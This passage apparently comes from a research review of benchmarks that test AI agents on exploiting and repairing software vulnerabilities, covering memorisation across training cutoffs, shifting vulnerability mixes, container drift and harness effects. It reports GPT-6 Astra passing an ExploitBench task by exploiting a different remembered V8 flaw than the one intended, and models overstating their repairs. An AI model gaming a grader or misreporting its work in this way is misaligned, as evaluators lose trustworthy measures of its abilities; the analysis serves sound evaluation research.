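| GPT-5.1 Codex | 28 of 58 (48.3%) | 19 of 42 (45.2%) | 3.0 points |

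Both models did slightly worse on the newer bugs, but neither difference is statistically significant. For Codex Max the p-value is 0.55, so a gap at least this large would appear about 55% of the time if the cutoff made no difference.

A confidence interval shows how much the test leaves open. The standard error of the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, from n₁ and n₂ tasks, is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

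For Codex Max, the standard error of the 6-point gap is √(0.586 × 0.414/58 + 0.524 × 0.476/42), or about 0.10 (10 points). The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, roughly 20 points, to each side of the gap, from −13 to +26 points. For the other model, the interval runs from about −17 to +23 points.

The data are therefore compatible with both no effect and a boost of 20 points on the older bugs, though they make a very large effect unlikely in this setting. Pu and colleagues conclude that success "is not sensitive to" cutoff dates, which is a bit stronger than their data support. Detecting a true gap of 6 points four times out of five would take about 1,000 bugs in each group, and detecting a gap of 20 points at the same rate would take about 100.

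Randomness between runs adds to the problem. When Pu and colleagues ran Codex Max a second time, it reproduced 52 bugs, down from 56. It failed on 11 that it had reproduced the first time and reproduced 7 that it had missed.

The models' first attempts are further evidence against simple recall. If a model had memorised an attack, its first program should often work. Codex Max succeeded with its first program on six bugs and the other model on ten, with three from after the cutoff in each case. Newer bugs therefore made up 6 of the 16 first-program successes (38%), compared with 42% of all tasks. That is about what one would expect if recall played no part, although 16 cases is a small sample.

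Memorization may also help little on these tasks. The agent is given the patch, which shows where the flaw is, and only has to crash the kernel. The Linux kernel is one of the best-documented programs, so a model's training data covers much of the code involved in vulnerabilities disclosed before and after the cutoff. If scores drop in LiveCVEBench because models are less familiar with the code, the drop should be smaller in a benchmark built on a single famous project, as it is in this study.

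ExploitBench also uses a single famous project and supplies the patch, but it requires much more than a crash. Published attack code may matter most for the later steps, where an agent must turn a crash into control of the program. That might help explain why the results for V8 and the Linux kernel look so different, but no study has tested this explanation with the same flaws and models.

Two other studies also don't support a general decline in scores. The CyberGym comparison mentioned earlier showed no significant difference across the cutoff. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 23 studies, describes a study by Haddad and colleagues in which models judged which vulnerabilities deserve attention first. The models' performance could be higher on vulnerabilities from after the knowledge cutoff.

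Memory can't produce that pattern. Ullah and colleagues take it as a sign that the vulnerability records differ between periods, so the newer cases may be easier to rank. The task doesn't require a working attack, so the result is weak evidence about whether agents can exploit new flaws. It does show that H can be negative, meaning that the newer tasks are easier. A split could then find no gap even though the model benefited from exposure to the older ones in training.

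### What a remembered attack would be worth

Researchers can also estimate how much memory helps without comparing dates, by giving some agents the material they might otherwise remember. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for a different reason in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*. Their KEX-bench has 45 tasks built from 40 vulnerabilities in Linux and Windows. The agent must do more than cause a crash: it must gain a specific form of control, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen place in the kernel's memory. In one condition the agent gets a description of the flaw and the patch, and in the other it also gets a reference proof of concept as a starting point.

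Claude Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, solved 15 of the 45 tasks (33%) without the extra code and 31 (69%) with it. Across all 11 combinations of model and harness, the success rate rose from 7.5% to 22.8%.

These results suggest values for the formula in the previous section, where a is the success rate on familiar tasks and b the rate on unfamiliar ones. If Opus 4.6 remembered every proof of concept perfectly, it would perform roughly like an agent that had been given the code. Then a would be about 69% and b about 33%, and full exposure would inflate its score by about 36 points. The effect would be smaller in practice because models remember code imperfectly. But it could be larger if the model already remembered some of the code in the first condition, which would make 33% too high an estimate of b. A model that remembered a complete attack, and not just a starting point,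 could also gain more.

The experiment makes it plausible that memorization substantially affects results on hard exploitation tasks, but it doesn't show that models remember the code. The agent still failed in 77% of the 495 runs that had the reference code, so even perfect recall of a proof of concept would often not be enough.

### Newer groups that shrink to nothing

Jang and colleagues decided not to report separate KEX-bench success rates for vulnerabilities from before and after the models' cutoffs. Only three of the 40 vulnerabilities are from after the cutoffs, and they also differ in platform and difficulty. A comparison would seem useful, given how much the reference code helped.

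With three tasks, a success rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Even if a model solved none of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on such tasks would extend up to 71%. CheckerBench has the same problem when split by release date, because only three of its 300 flaws are new. Even a large benchmark gives an imprecise score on new tasks if nearly all of its tasks are old.

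The group of vulnerabilities disclosed after training shrinks each time developers train a model on more recent data. Of Pu and colleagues' 100 bugs, 42 were from after September 2024, but the team stopped collecting on 24 November 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol's training data runs to February 2026, so all 100 bugs would predate its cutoff, leaving no newer ones to compare. The CVEs that Luo and colleagues used to build their first 190 tasks would all predate it too.

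OpenAI's set of flaws from the summer of 2026 is new to Astra, but it won't be new to a model whose training data extends past August. The set also has only 20 flaws. If Astra had simply passed or failed on each one, the sampling error on its 39% score would be about 21 points either way. That is precise enough to show that the score is below 100%, but not to measure a modest drop in performance.

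Researchers could get larger groups by waiting for more vulnerabilities, but new models would arrive in the meantime. They could also combine vulnerabilities from many projects, as Luo and colleagues do, but the older and newer groups would then contain different software. Or they could compare a model's scores on the two groups when it comes out, then test the same model again on later vulnerabilities. The model's training cutoff stays fixed, so the newer group grows every month. But by the time the group is large enough to give a precise answer, people may no longer use the model.

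## When the test set no longer resembles current vulnerabilities

Even if no model had read about the flaws in a benchmark and memorised the answers, the score could still become misleading. People use it to judge how well an agent would do on the software in use today, but the tasks come from flaws that the builders chose, perhaps years ago. A benchmark is representative if an agent's success rate on it is close to its success rate on the flaws the reader cares about.

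These two rates can diverge as software changes. New kinds of software bring new kinds of flaw. Programmers stop making some old mistakes, for example when they switch to a language that checks every memory access. Targets also gain defences that make familiar kinds of flaw harder to exploit.

### Flaws in AI tools

Luo and colleagues built LiveCVEBench from CVEs published between May and December 2025. These often included a new kind of flaw, found in AI tools such as LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. Luo and colleagues found no flaws of this kind in existing benchmarks. In LiveCVEBench, 10% of the 190 tasks are related to AI.

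That 10% is not an estimate of how common such flaws are, because the mix of tasks partly reflects how the team chose flaws and which ones were easy to rebuild in a Linux container. The CVE list gained 7,152 entries in December 2025 alone, but the team picked only 554 candidates from all eight months. They favoured flaws with a public patch or attack code, marked down those that needed special hardware or proprietary software, and limited how many could come from one project or one type of weakness. Their AI agents then tried to rebuild each flaw in a working environment, and succeeded for 69.5% of cross-site scripting flaws but only 46.1% of flaws in shell scripts.

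Attackers exploit flaws in AI tools. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, of which 28 (5.7%) were in AI systems. In attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, intruders stole credentials, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to move on to other machines. CyberGym consists of memory errors, so its results are weak evidence of how an agent would handle such targets. The omission is still fairly small, though, when measured by the number of exploited flaws.

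### Published flaws and exploited flaws

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of software weaknesses, and ranks the most dangerous ones each year. Its *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) describes a dataset of 39,080 CVE records from June 2024 to June 2025. A weakness ranks high if it causes many of the recorded flaws and those flaws have high severity scores. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) describes a second ranking, which applies the same scoring method to 182 flaws that attackers are known to have used. Those flaws come from a catalogue kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

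| Weakness | What goes wrong | Rank among published flaws | Rank among exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser | 1 | 10 |
| SQL injection | input changes a database query | 2 | not in top 10 |
| Cross-site request forgery | a user unknowingly sends a request for the attacker | 3 | not in top 10 |
| Missing authorization | the program does not check what a user may do | 4 | not in top 10 |
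| Out-of-bounds write | the program writes outside its reserved memory | 5 | 3 |
| Use after free | the program uses memory it has already released | 7 | 2 |
| OS command injection | input runs as a command on the operating system | 9 | 1 |
| Missing authentication | a critical function requires no login | 21 | 4 |

Web flaws lead the published ranking, while command injection and memory errors lead the ranking of exploited weaknesses. Three of the top ten exploited weaknesses are memory errors, so CyberGym, which tests memory errors, is closer to what attackers do than the published ranking suggests. But CyberGym contains no OS command injection, the top exploited weakness.

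The list of exploited flaws has gaps too. MITRE points out that defenders may fail to notice some attacks, such as cross-site request forgery, where part of the attack happens outside the victim's network. Catalogues also disagree about which flaws attackers have used. VulnCheck saw attackers try 61 of its 495 flaws on vulnerable decoy machines it runs, and only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalogue.

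### How the mix is shifting

Missing authorization rose five places in the 2025 ranking of published flaws and out-of-bounds writes fell two, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* (2025). Such changes are hard to interpret because MITRE also changed how it counts. In 2025 it stopped converting all records to a simplified list of 130 weaknesses. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) gives the example of CWE-269, a weakness in how programs manage privileges, which had 219 records but would have had 633 if MITRE had still included the more specific weaknesses beneath it. MITRE also revises the list of weaknesses itself. Version 5.0, released in October 2026, added 16 weaknesses and deprecated three, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

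Old weaknesses are slow to disappear. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* that CISA wants software makers to eliminate recurring ones at the source. But programmers have known for decades how to prevent SQL injection, and records of it still rose by almost 1,000 in the 2025 data, partly because labelling was more complete. A benchmark builder would still be wrong to drop SQL injection as a solved problem.

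Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*). Experts were then projecting 96,000 CVEs for the year, but *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the total had already passed 100,000 by mid-November. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concludes that AI is changing how quickly people find flaws and which types they find.

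*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found fewer low-risk flaws and more that are moderately risky or let an attacker run code remotely. High-risk disclosures rose 167%, from 131 in January to 350 in August, but their share of all disclosures rose only from 2.6% to 3.3% because the total also doubled. How well a benchmark represents current vulnerabilities depends on the mix of flaws, which can change little even when the number of dangerous ones rises sharply.

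Exploitation has grown more slowly than disclosure. VulnCheck counted 10% more newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVEs rose 45%. Garrity found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery (1.3%), about the same rate as for new CVEs in general. Exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so both exploitation figures may still rise.

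A third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and most of those were in WordPress plugins. In Google's data, 14% of exploited flaws affected edge and security appliances, such as firewalls. These often run proprietary software on special hardware, which Luo and colleagues' selection process scores lower. A benchmark built this way underrepresents these appliances from the start, and adding newer tasks chosen by the same process would not fix that.

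### A price index for vulnerabilities

Abdelnabi and colleagues propose a price index for security benchmarks, whose basket would contain tasks instead of goods. Benchmark builders would update the basket as organisations patch and upgrade their computers, servers and AI agents.

The score of such a benchmark is a weighted average. If class i makes up a share wᵢ of the flaws and the agent's success rate on it is rᵢ, then

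S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Class | Share of the benchmark | Agent's success rate | Share of current flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory flaws | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| Web flaws | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| AI-tool flaws | 0% | not tested | 20% |

The benchmark score is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58, or 58%. With the current shares, memory and web flaws contribute 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.41. AI-tool flaws add between 0 and 0.2, because the agent's success rate on them is unknown. The agent's true success rate on current flaws could be anywhere from 41% to 61%.

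The old score of 58% is inside this range, so the agent's true success rate on the new mix might be higher or lower than before. The range is as wide as the share of flaws in untested classes, here 20 points. If AI tools made up 5.7% of the mix, as in VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws, the range would be less than 6 points wide.

Dropping the untested class and rescaling the other weights gives 0.41/0.8, or about 51%, but this assumes that the agent does as well on AI tools as it does on average on the other flaws, which nobody has checked. Adding even a few AI-tool tasks would be better. If the agent solved about half of 25 such tasks, the 95% margin of error for that class would be about 20 points. Because the class has a weight of 0.2, that would add only about ±4 points of uncertainty to the total.

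Reweighting also assumes that success rates within each class stay the same. Suppose today's memory flaws are better defended and the agent now solves 50% of them instead of 70%. Its true success rate would then be between 35% and 55%, but the benchmark would not show this drop because it still contains the old, easier targets. Better defences may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra did worse on V8's newer flaws than on its old ones. New weights can't correct this error, so benchmark builders also need new tasks within the old classes.

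The weights are a bigger difficulty. Price statisticians can survey households about their spending, but nobody has equally good data on vulnerabilities. CVE counts depend heavily on who looks for flaws and reports them. Garrity notes that exploited CVEs increased sharply from 2024, about when three WordPress security companies began assigning many more CVEs to plugins. A benchmark weighted by CVE counts would shift towards WordPress when such companies file more reports, even if WordPress sites were no more vulnerable. Weights based on exploited flaws would avoid some of this bias, but they would miss attacks that nobody detects.

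New weights also change an agent's score even when the agent itself hasn't changed, which makes new scores harder to compare with earlier ones. Benchmark builders can reduce both problems by publishing success rates for each class, so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Earlier datasets that outlived their data

Security researchers have used outdated tests before. Intrusion-detection systems monitor network traffic for signs of attack, and researchers test them on recorded traffic in which the attacks are labelled. For many years the standard dataset was KDD Cup 99, from a 1999 data-mining competition. Its traffic came from a simulated military network that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had set up in 1998. Abdelnabi and colleagues date the obsolete datasets to the early 1990s, but the analysis they cite examines KDD Cup 99.

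In 2009, Tavallaee and colleagues found that about three quarters of the records in the KDD Cup 99 dataset were duplicates, so detectors could score well by recognising the most frequent attacks. Their revised version, NSL-KDD, removed the duplicates but kept the 1998 traffic. It was a fairer test of how well detectors handled the attacks of that time, but it didn't measure how well they handled later ones.

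Research on malware classifiers, programs that decide whether an app is malicious, produced a way to measure how their performance decays. In 2019, Pendlebury and colleagues published *TESSERACT*, a study of 129,000 Android apps spanning three years. Earlier studies had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct and the share of malware caught, and 1 is perfect.) But researchers had often mixed apps from different years at random, so classifiers were trained on some apps that were newer than the ones used to test them. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained classifiers only on older apps and tested them on later ones, performance was much lower and declined over time.

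They summarised the decline with a measure called area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the classifier's performance in test period k, and there are N periods, then

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1

The formula averages the scores for each pair of neighbouring periods and then averages the results. With invented F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 over three periods, the pair averages are 0.8 and 0.6, and the AUT is 0.7. A classifier with a constant F1 of 0.7 would have the same AUT, so researchers should also plot the scores over time to show whether performance is falling.

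AUT measures how well a fixed classifier performs as malware changes, whereas an ageing agent benchmark is a fixed test. Researchers could apply the measure to agents by testing one model on vulnerabilities from successive months. A decline in the model's score would show that its performance on old vulnerabilities is a poor guide to its performance on new ones, though the new ones might simply be harder.

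### Measuring drift in the test itself

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured how outdated five benchmarks of factual questions had become. One of them, from 2023, still gives China as the most populous country, although the answer is now India. Jiang and colleagues picked out the questions whose answers change over time, found current answers with an automated web search, and compared them with both the benchmarks' answers and the responses of eight models.

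Their Dataset Drift Score is the share of these time-sensitive questions for which the benchmark's answer is out of date. In July 2025 it ranged from 24% to 64%. The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share for which a model gives the current answer and the benchmark marks it wrong. It reached 24% for GPT-4o mini on one benchmark. The Temporal Alignment Gap is the share of a model's answers that match current facts minus the share that match the benchmark. It was positive in 70% of cases, meaning the model's answers matched current facts more often than they matched the benchmark.

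A benchmark's age was a poor guide to its drift, although Jiang and colleagues conclude that newer benchmarks have drifted less. BoolQ and Natural Questions came out two months apart in 2019, but their drift scores were 64% and 24%. TriviaQA, two years older than both, scored 37%. Some of the measured drift may be error, since human checkers judged only about 90% of the automated search's answers accurate.

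The Dataset Drift Score would not work well for benchmarks like CyberGym. A factual answer can become false, but an old program in a container still crashes on the same file, so CyberGym's drift score would be zero however unusual its flaws became. A more useful measure would compare the benchmark's mix with the current one. If wᵢ is a class's share of the benchmark and vᵢ its share of current flaws, the standard distance between the two mixes is

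D = ½ × (|w₁ − v₁| + |w₂ − v₂| + … + |wₙ − vₙ|)

In the price-index example, D is ½ × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3, so the builders would have to replace 30% of the tasks to match the current mix. D is also the most that the new mix alone can change the score, which here means 30 points in either direction. The actual change may be much smaller, and it would be zero if the agent were equally good at all three classes.

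### Unpatched systems and the choice of population

There is good evidence, however, that old flaws still matter because many people don't install patches. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of Garrity's analysis, reports that 320 of the 884 flaws first known to be exploited in 2025 (36%) had CVE entries more than a year old. In the first half of 2026 the figure was 148 of 495 (30%), including 55 with entries more than four years old. Because each flaw is counted only when evidence of its exploitation first appears, these figures leave out old flaws that attackers have been using for years.

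Other figures suggest that attackers mostly go after recent flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports on data from Rapid7, another security company, in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. In VulnCheck's data for early 2026, only 39% of the flaws had evidence of exploitation within a month of publication, so the two companies probably count different sets of flaws or date exploitation differently.

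Whether an old benchmark is still useful depends on which flaws its score is meant to represent. A company that wants to know how easily an agent could break into its network needs a test that resembles the software it runs, including programs it has not patched for years, so replacing every old task with a new one would make the test less representative. An AI developer that wants to know whether its model can exploit flaws in fully updated software needs recent targets with current defences. A software team choosing an agent to repair its code needs flaws like those reported to it, whether or not attackers use them.

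The objection also doesn't justify keeping every old task, because a benchmark's old flaws may not be in software that people still run. The MNG flaw in CyberGym matters to an attacker only if someone still uses the unpatched version or a product that contains it. The old flaws that attackers exploit may be mostly in other kinds of software, such as website plugins and firewalls. Builders who use the objection to defend a benchmark would need to show that its targets are still in use, for example with scans that count vulnerable machines on the internet. Such scans would miss software that can't be reached from the internet, including many programs that open image files.

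## Software environments, tools and hosted models that change between runs

A benchmark's scores can change from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to the models' ability, even if attackers still use the flaws it tests. The vulnerable program depends on an operating system and libraries, the agent works through a harness, and the model often runs on its developer's servers. Any of these can change while the benchmark's name and task list stay the same.

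### What a rebuilt container contains

Benchmark builders usually describe a container in a recipe, a text file of commands that assemble it. LiveCVEBench has a task on CVE-2025-10686, a flaw in a WordPress plugin that lets a logged-in editor make the server load files it should not. Luo and colleagues store the vulnerable plugin, version 1.2.2, with the task, so every rebuild includes it. Most other parts are downloaded each time someone runs the recipe. WordPress itself comes from an image tagged "6.4-php8.1-apache", and a publisher can attach the same tag to a newer build. The recipe also installs a database client and several tools without specifying versions, and downloads the current copy of WordPress's command-line tool.

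A container built from this recipe a year later would probably still have the flaw, because the flaw is in the stored plugin. But a new version of the command-line tool could break the script that sets up the website, and then the task would not start.

A broken build is easy to notice, but testers may overlook a build that works and no longer contains the flaw. This can happen when the flaw is in a component that the main program uses and the build recipe downloads the component's latest version, which includes the fix. In *ARVO*, Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026) traced the fix for one bug to such a component. Rebuilding the old main program with the newest component would leave no bug to find, so every agent would fail.

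Changes in dependencies (dependency drift) can also alter what a flaw does. For example, an attack may need to overwrite a value exactly 64 bytes past the end of a buffer. If a newer library arranges memory differently, that value may be 80 bytes away, and the attack may crash the program instead of taking control of it. Tests that require only a crash are less sensitive to these layout changes if the program is built with sanitizers, which detect the illegal access itself.

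### How many old bugs survive a rebuild

ARVO is a collection of 6,138 vulnerabilities from 311 open-source projects, with the material needed to rebuild them. The vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs and records the crashes. OSS-Fuzz has its own tool for reproducing old bugs, which Mei and colleagues compared with ARVO on 100 randomly chosen bugs.

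| Components in the build | Reproduced by ARVO | Reproduced by the OSS-Fuzz tool |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41 of 47 | 27 of 47 |
| Two to four | 19 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Five to ten | 9 of 10 | none of 10 |
| More than ten | 12 of 14 | none of 14 |
| All builds | 81 of 100 | 37 of 100 |

The OSS-Fuzz tool restores the main program to its old version but leaves the dependencies at their current versions. ImageMagick, an image-processing program, relies on 15 components, and old build commands often fail on newer versions of them. The tool reproduced none of the 24 bugs in builds with five or more components.

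ARVO restores the old dependency versions and the old base image, and replaces dead download links. Mei and colleagues switched these repairs off to see how much each one mattered. With all three, ARVO reproduced 81 bugs. It reproduced 46 without the old dependency versions, 50 without the old base image, 54 without the repaired links, and 34 without any of the repairs.

Switching off each repair separately lost 35, 31 and 27 bugs, a total of 93, but switching off all three together lost only 47, so many bugs must need more than one repair. The results for pairs of repairs allow a finer estimate. If a bug fails in a combined test exactly when it fails in at least one of the single tests, then 22 bugs need all three repairs, 2 need two and 23 need one. A builder who restores only the dependency versions would recover 12 of the 47.

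Mei and colleagues don't break down the 100 bugs by age, so these numbers don't give a yearly rate of decay. Drift is also only one cause of the OSS-Fuzz tool's low score. The tool swaps in the old source code after the container is built, which undoes earlier preparation steps and breaks some builds, so the experiment with ARVO's own repairs is better evidence that drift disables many old bugs.

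Dead links are easy to repair. Mei and colleagues found only 53 missing resources in eight years of records, and one repair often makes many bugs reproducible again. The PCRE text-matching library, for example, moved from an old server to GitHub, which broke the build scripts that used the old address. But nobody can repair a link if no copy of the software remains. Luo and colleagues checked the 499 tasks that their AI agents reported as successfully rebuilt and found that in 94 of them the agents had substituted imitation code for the real program. In 42 of those, the real source was inaccessible, for example because someone had deleted the repository or the software was behind a paywall. The vulnerabilities were all from 2025, so source code can disappear within months, although the paywalled programs may never have been freely available.

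### Whether CyberGym has the same problem

Lee and Brumley write that dependency drift was a challenge for both ARVO and CyberGym. They are right about ARVO, since its main purpose is to overcome drift in OSS-Fuzz builds. The evidence for CyberGym is weaker. Wang and colleagues took 1,368 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks from ARVO and collected the other 139 themselves. They reran the reference input for every task to confirm that it still worked, and they report no trouble with drift in the main text of their paper. Their closest remark to the subject is that earlier benchmarks stayed small because they relied on manual work or "brittle data sources".

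CyberGym is somewhat exposed to drift because anyone who rebuilds its containers relies on ARVO's repairs. Most users don't need to rebuild them, since Mei and colleagues publish finished images for the vulnerable and fixed version of each bug, 12,276 in all, and these don't change when a library is updated.

A finished image can still depend on outside services during a run. In the MNG task, GPT-4.1 downloaded and installed a tool for viewing raw bytes that was missing from the image. If the package server stops supporting the image's old operating system, the same agent in the same image will have to work without that tool.

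### ExploitBench's remedy

Lee and Brumley built dated environments for ExploitBench in which the base image is specified by its digest, a long number computed from the image's contents. Any change to the image produces a different digest, whereas a publisher can move a tag to a new image. System packages come from a Debian archive that stores dated copies of its whole collection, so a rebuild in 2028 would install the package versions available on the original date. Lee and Brumley also fix the build tools and every dependency listed in V8's dependency file to the date of the original experiment. They compiled their grading server into a single program that needs no outside libraries.

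In its comparison with other benchmarks, ExploitBench describes its rebuilds as "bit-identical", meaning that they would match the original down to the last bit. In the main text, it claims only that rebuilds will use the same dependencies to within a day. Identical dependencies don't guarantee an identical program, because compilers can, for instance, write the time of the build into the file. ExploitBench came out in May 2026, so nobody has yet tested its approach over several years.

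A digest or a date identifies the right file but doesn't preserve it. If the Debian archive closed or a registry deleted the base image, the recipe would fail, though testers would know exactly what was missing. Storing the finished images is safer, but 41 images at about 80 gigabytes each before compression could occupy 3.3 terabytes, or less if they share parts. Mei and colleagues would prefer that services like OSS-Fuzz save the whole build environment when they find a bug, so that nobody has to reconstruct it later.

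### Old software and unplanned solutions

Fixing software versions, which engineers call pinning, keeps a task repeatable, but the software falls behind what people use. Pinning also preserves every other flaw in the old software. Researchers later find and publish some of those flaws, giving an agent more ways to succeed than the builders intended.

In the clearest documented case, GPT-6 Astra completed an ExploitBench task on one V8 flaw by exploiting a different one it remembered. The grader could credit this because it tests control of memory and code execution only on the vulnerable version of V8. It doesn't check whether the same attack fails once developers have patched the intended flaw.

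CyberGym has such a check, and its results suggest how many extra flaws old programs can contain. Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs from their agents that crashed the patched versions, so each must have triggered a problem the patch had not fixed. Only 35 still crashed the latest versions of the programs. Later changes to the software had removed the problems behind the other 724 or made them unreachable. Many inputs may have hit the same flaw, and the agents probably found most of the flaws by chance, without having read about them, but a model that did know about them would have had many to choose from.

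In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) examined a capture-the-flag challenge that normally has a single goal, retrieving the flag. Security researchers reviewed it and listed 20 vulnerabilities, some of them unintended. Some or all of these may have been known when the challenge was new, so the list is evidence that small targets offer several routes of attack, but it doesn't show that more appear as a target ages.

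Comparing the vulnerable and patched versions blocks most unplanned routes in tests that name one flaw, but it doesn't help when the agent's job is to report everything it finds. Those tests need an answer key, which will be missing any vulnerability disclosed after it was written. Conde and colleagues recommend that experts periodically review reports that match nothing in the key, add the valid ones, and rescore earlier runs. Suppose an agent reports 30 flaws and 20 of them match a key of 40, so it has found 50% of the known flaws. If experts confirm 5 of the other 10 reports, the key grows to 45 and the agent's score rises to 56%. A second agent that found 20 of the original 40 and none of the new ones drops from 50% to 44%.

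Builders could also move an old flaw into newer software. Mei and colleagues tried a version of this by undoing old fixes so that one copy of a program contained many past flaws. For the document software GhostPDL, 45 of 177 historical flaws worked in the combined version. Of the 132 that failed, 63 failed because an easier flaw crashed the program first, 42 because the recorded input no longer triggered the flaw, and 27 because the old fix no longer matched the code. The team chose the version of the program that could hold the most flaws, and a recent version would hold fewer. Moving flaws forward therefore keeps only a minority of tasks, and a program with 45 known flaws gives an agent many unplanned ways to complete a task.

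### When tools and web services change

The agent's tools change too. ExploitBench gives every model the same six tools, which let it run commands, list files, read files, write files, get the instructions and submit attacks for grading. According to the instructions, the agent sees at most 2,000 characters of a command's output, and commands stop after 60 seconds. An update that raised either limit could help an agent that reads long crash reports or compiles large programs, even with the same task and model.

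ExploitBench offers its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The tool server is inside the container, so pinning the container also fixes the server's version. But the program that connects to the server may be a commercial product, such as OpenAI's Codex, that its developer updates regularly.

The protocol also changes. Its March 2025 revision let programs send several requests in one batch, and the June 2025 revision removed that feature. Two programs can agree on a shared version when they connect, but only if the newer one still supports the older version. Lee and Brumley don't report scores from before and after a protocol revision, so the effect on ExploitBench is unknown.

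Live web services have caused larger problems. ToolBench, which Qin and colleagues released in 2023 to test how well models use online services, relied on more than 16,000 services from a commercial marketplace. By the following year, many had changed or stopped working, and researchers had trouble reproducing the published scores. Guo and colleagues responded with *StableToolBench* (2024), which replaces the live services with a virtual server that replays stored responses. When there is no stored response, a language model imitates the service. This makes scores more stable, but the imitation may differ from the real service's response.

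OSWorld, the test of everyday computer work in which 13 of 46 browser tasks broke, now has a successor, OSWorld 2.0, which includes an offline set of tasks that need no internet access. OpenAI reports results for this set and gives the date of the version, 8 August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%. Changes to live websites can't break these tasks, and readers can use the date to identify exactly which tasks the scores cover. But the set leaves out work on live websites, so its scores can't stand in for scores on the full test. The date also doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable, because developers can modify the tasks and grading. Anthropic had published OSWorld 2.0 scores from modified tasks and grading, and OpenAI instead used scores from the official settings for the Claude models in its comparison.

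### How much the harness matters

Luo and colleagues ran several models on the same LiveCVEBench tasks in more than one harness. Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 42.33% of the vulnerabilities in one harness and 27.78% in another.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Mini-SWE-Agent | OpenHands | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.33% | 41.27% | 30.16% | 27.78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.10% | 34.39% | 27.51% | 24.34% |
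| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.63% | 27.51% | 14.81% | not run |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 21.16% | 20.11% | 12.70% | not run |

The four models rank in the same order in every harness that ran them, but comparisons across harnesses are misleading. Gemini 3 Pro in Terminus-2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, although it trailed Opus by more than 12 points whenever both used the same harness.

Opus's 14.6-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error with about 190 tasks is roughly 5 points. A larger token budget doesn't explain the pattern either, because Opus solved fewer tasks in OpenHands than in Terminus-2 while using two and a half times as many tokens per successful repair (about 1.07 million).

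Luo and colleagues attribute Claude Code's low scores to its built-in instructions. Mini-SWE-Agent requires the model to run tests on its repair, but Claude Code does not, and they found that models without this rule stop too early because they overestimate their repairs. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't try adding the rule to Claude Code. If they are right, a product update that changes one line of the instructions could move the score by several points, even if the benchmark and model stay the same. A score from a commercial harness is therefore hard to interpret without the version number, which Conde and colleagues do record (Claude Code 2.1.107).

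Changing the harness does not always change the success rate much. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on CyberGym in four harnesses, two built for general programming and two for hacking competitions, and the success rates were similar. They were also all below 10%, which left little room for large differences. But the harnesses succeeded on different tasks, and combined they solved 18.4%, nearly double the best single result. Some of that increase would have appeared even with four runs of one harness, because a model's results vary between runs.

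Harness effects can also have mundane causes. The automatic reminders described earlier halved Gemini 3.1 Pro's total on ExploitBench, but Lee and Brumley note that failures in the connection to the model, which ended runs early, were about three times as frequent with the reminders. Some of the apparent harm may have come from an unreliable service rather than the content of the reminders.

A harness can also hide differences between models. On OpenAI's internal test of unsafe behaviour during computer use, where lower scores are better, Sol scored 22.0% and Astra 2.4%. With Auto-review, a feature that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, the scores were 4.3% and 1.8%, which narrowed the gap from about 20 percentage points to 2.5.

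### Limits set for earlier models

Testers limit how long an agent may work, partly to control costs. Lee and Brumley considered limits on money and time but rejected both, because prices per token differ tenfold between models and the speed of a service can depend on the customer's contract and the day of the run. In ExploitGym, a two-hour limit allowed some models about eight times as many turns as others. Lee and Brumley therefore gave every model 300 turns.

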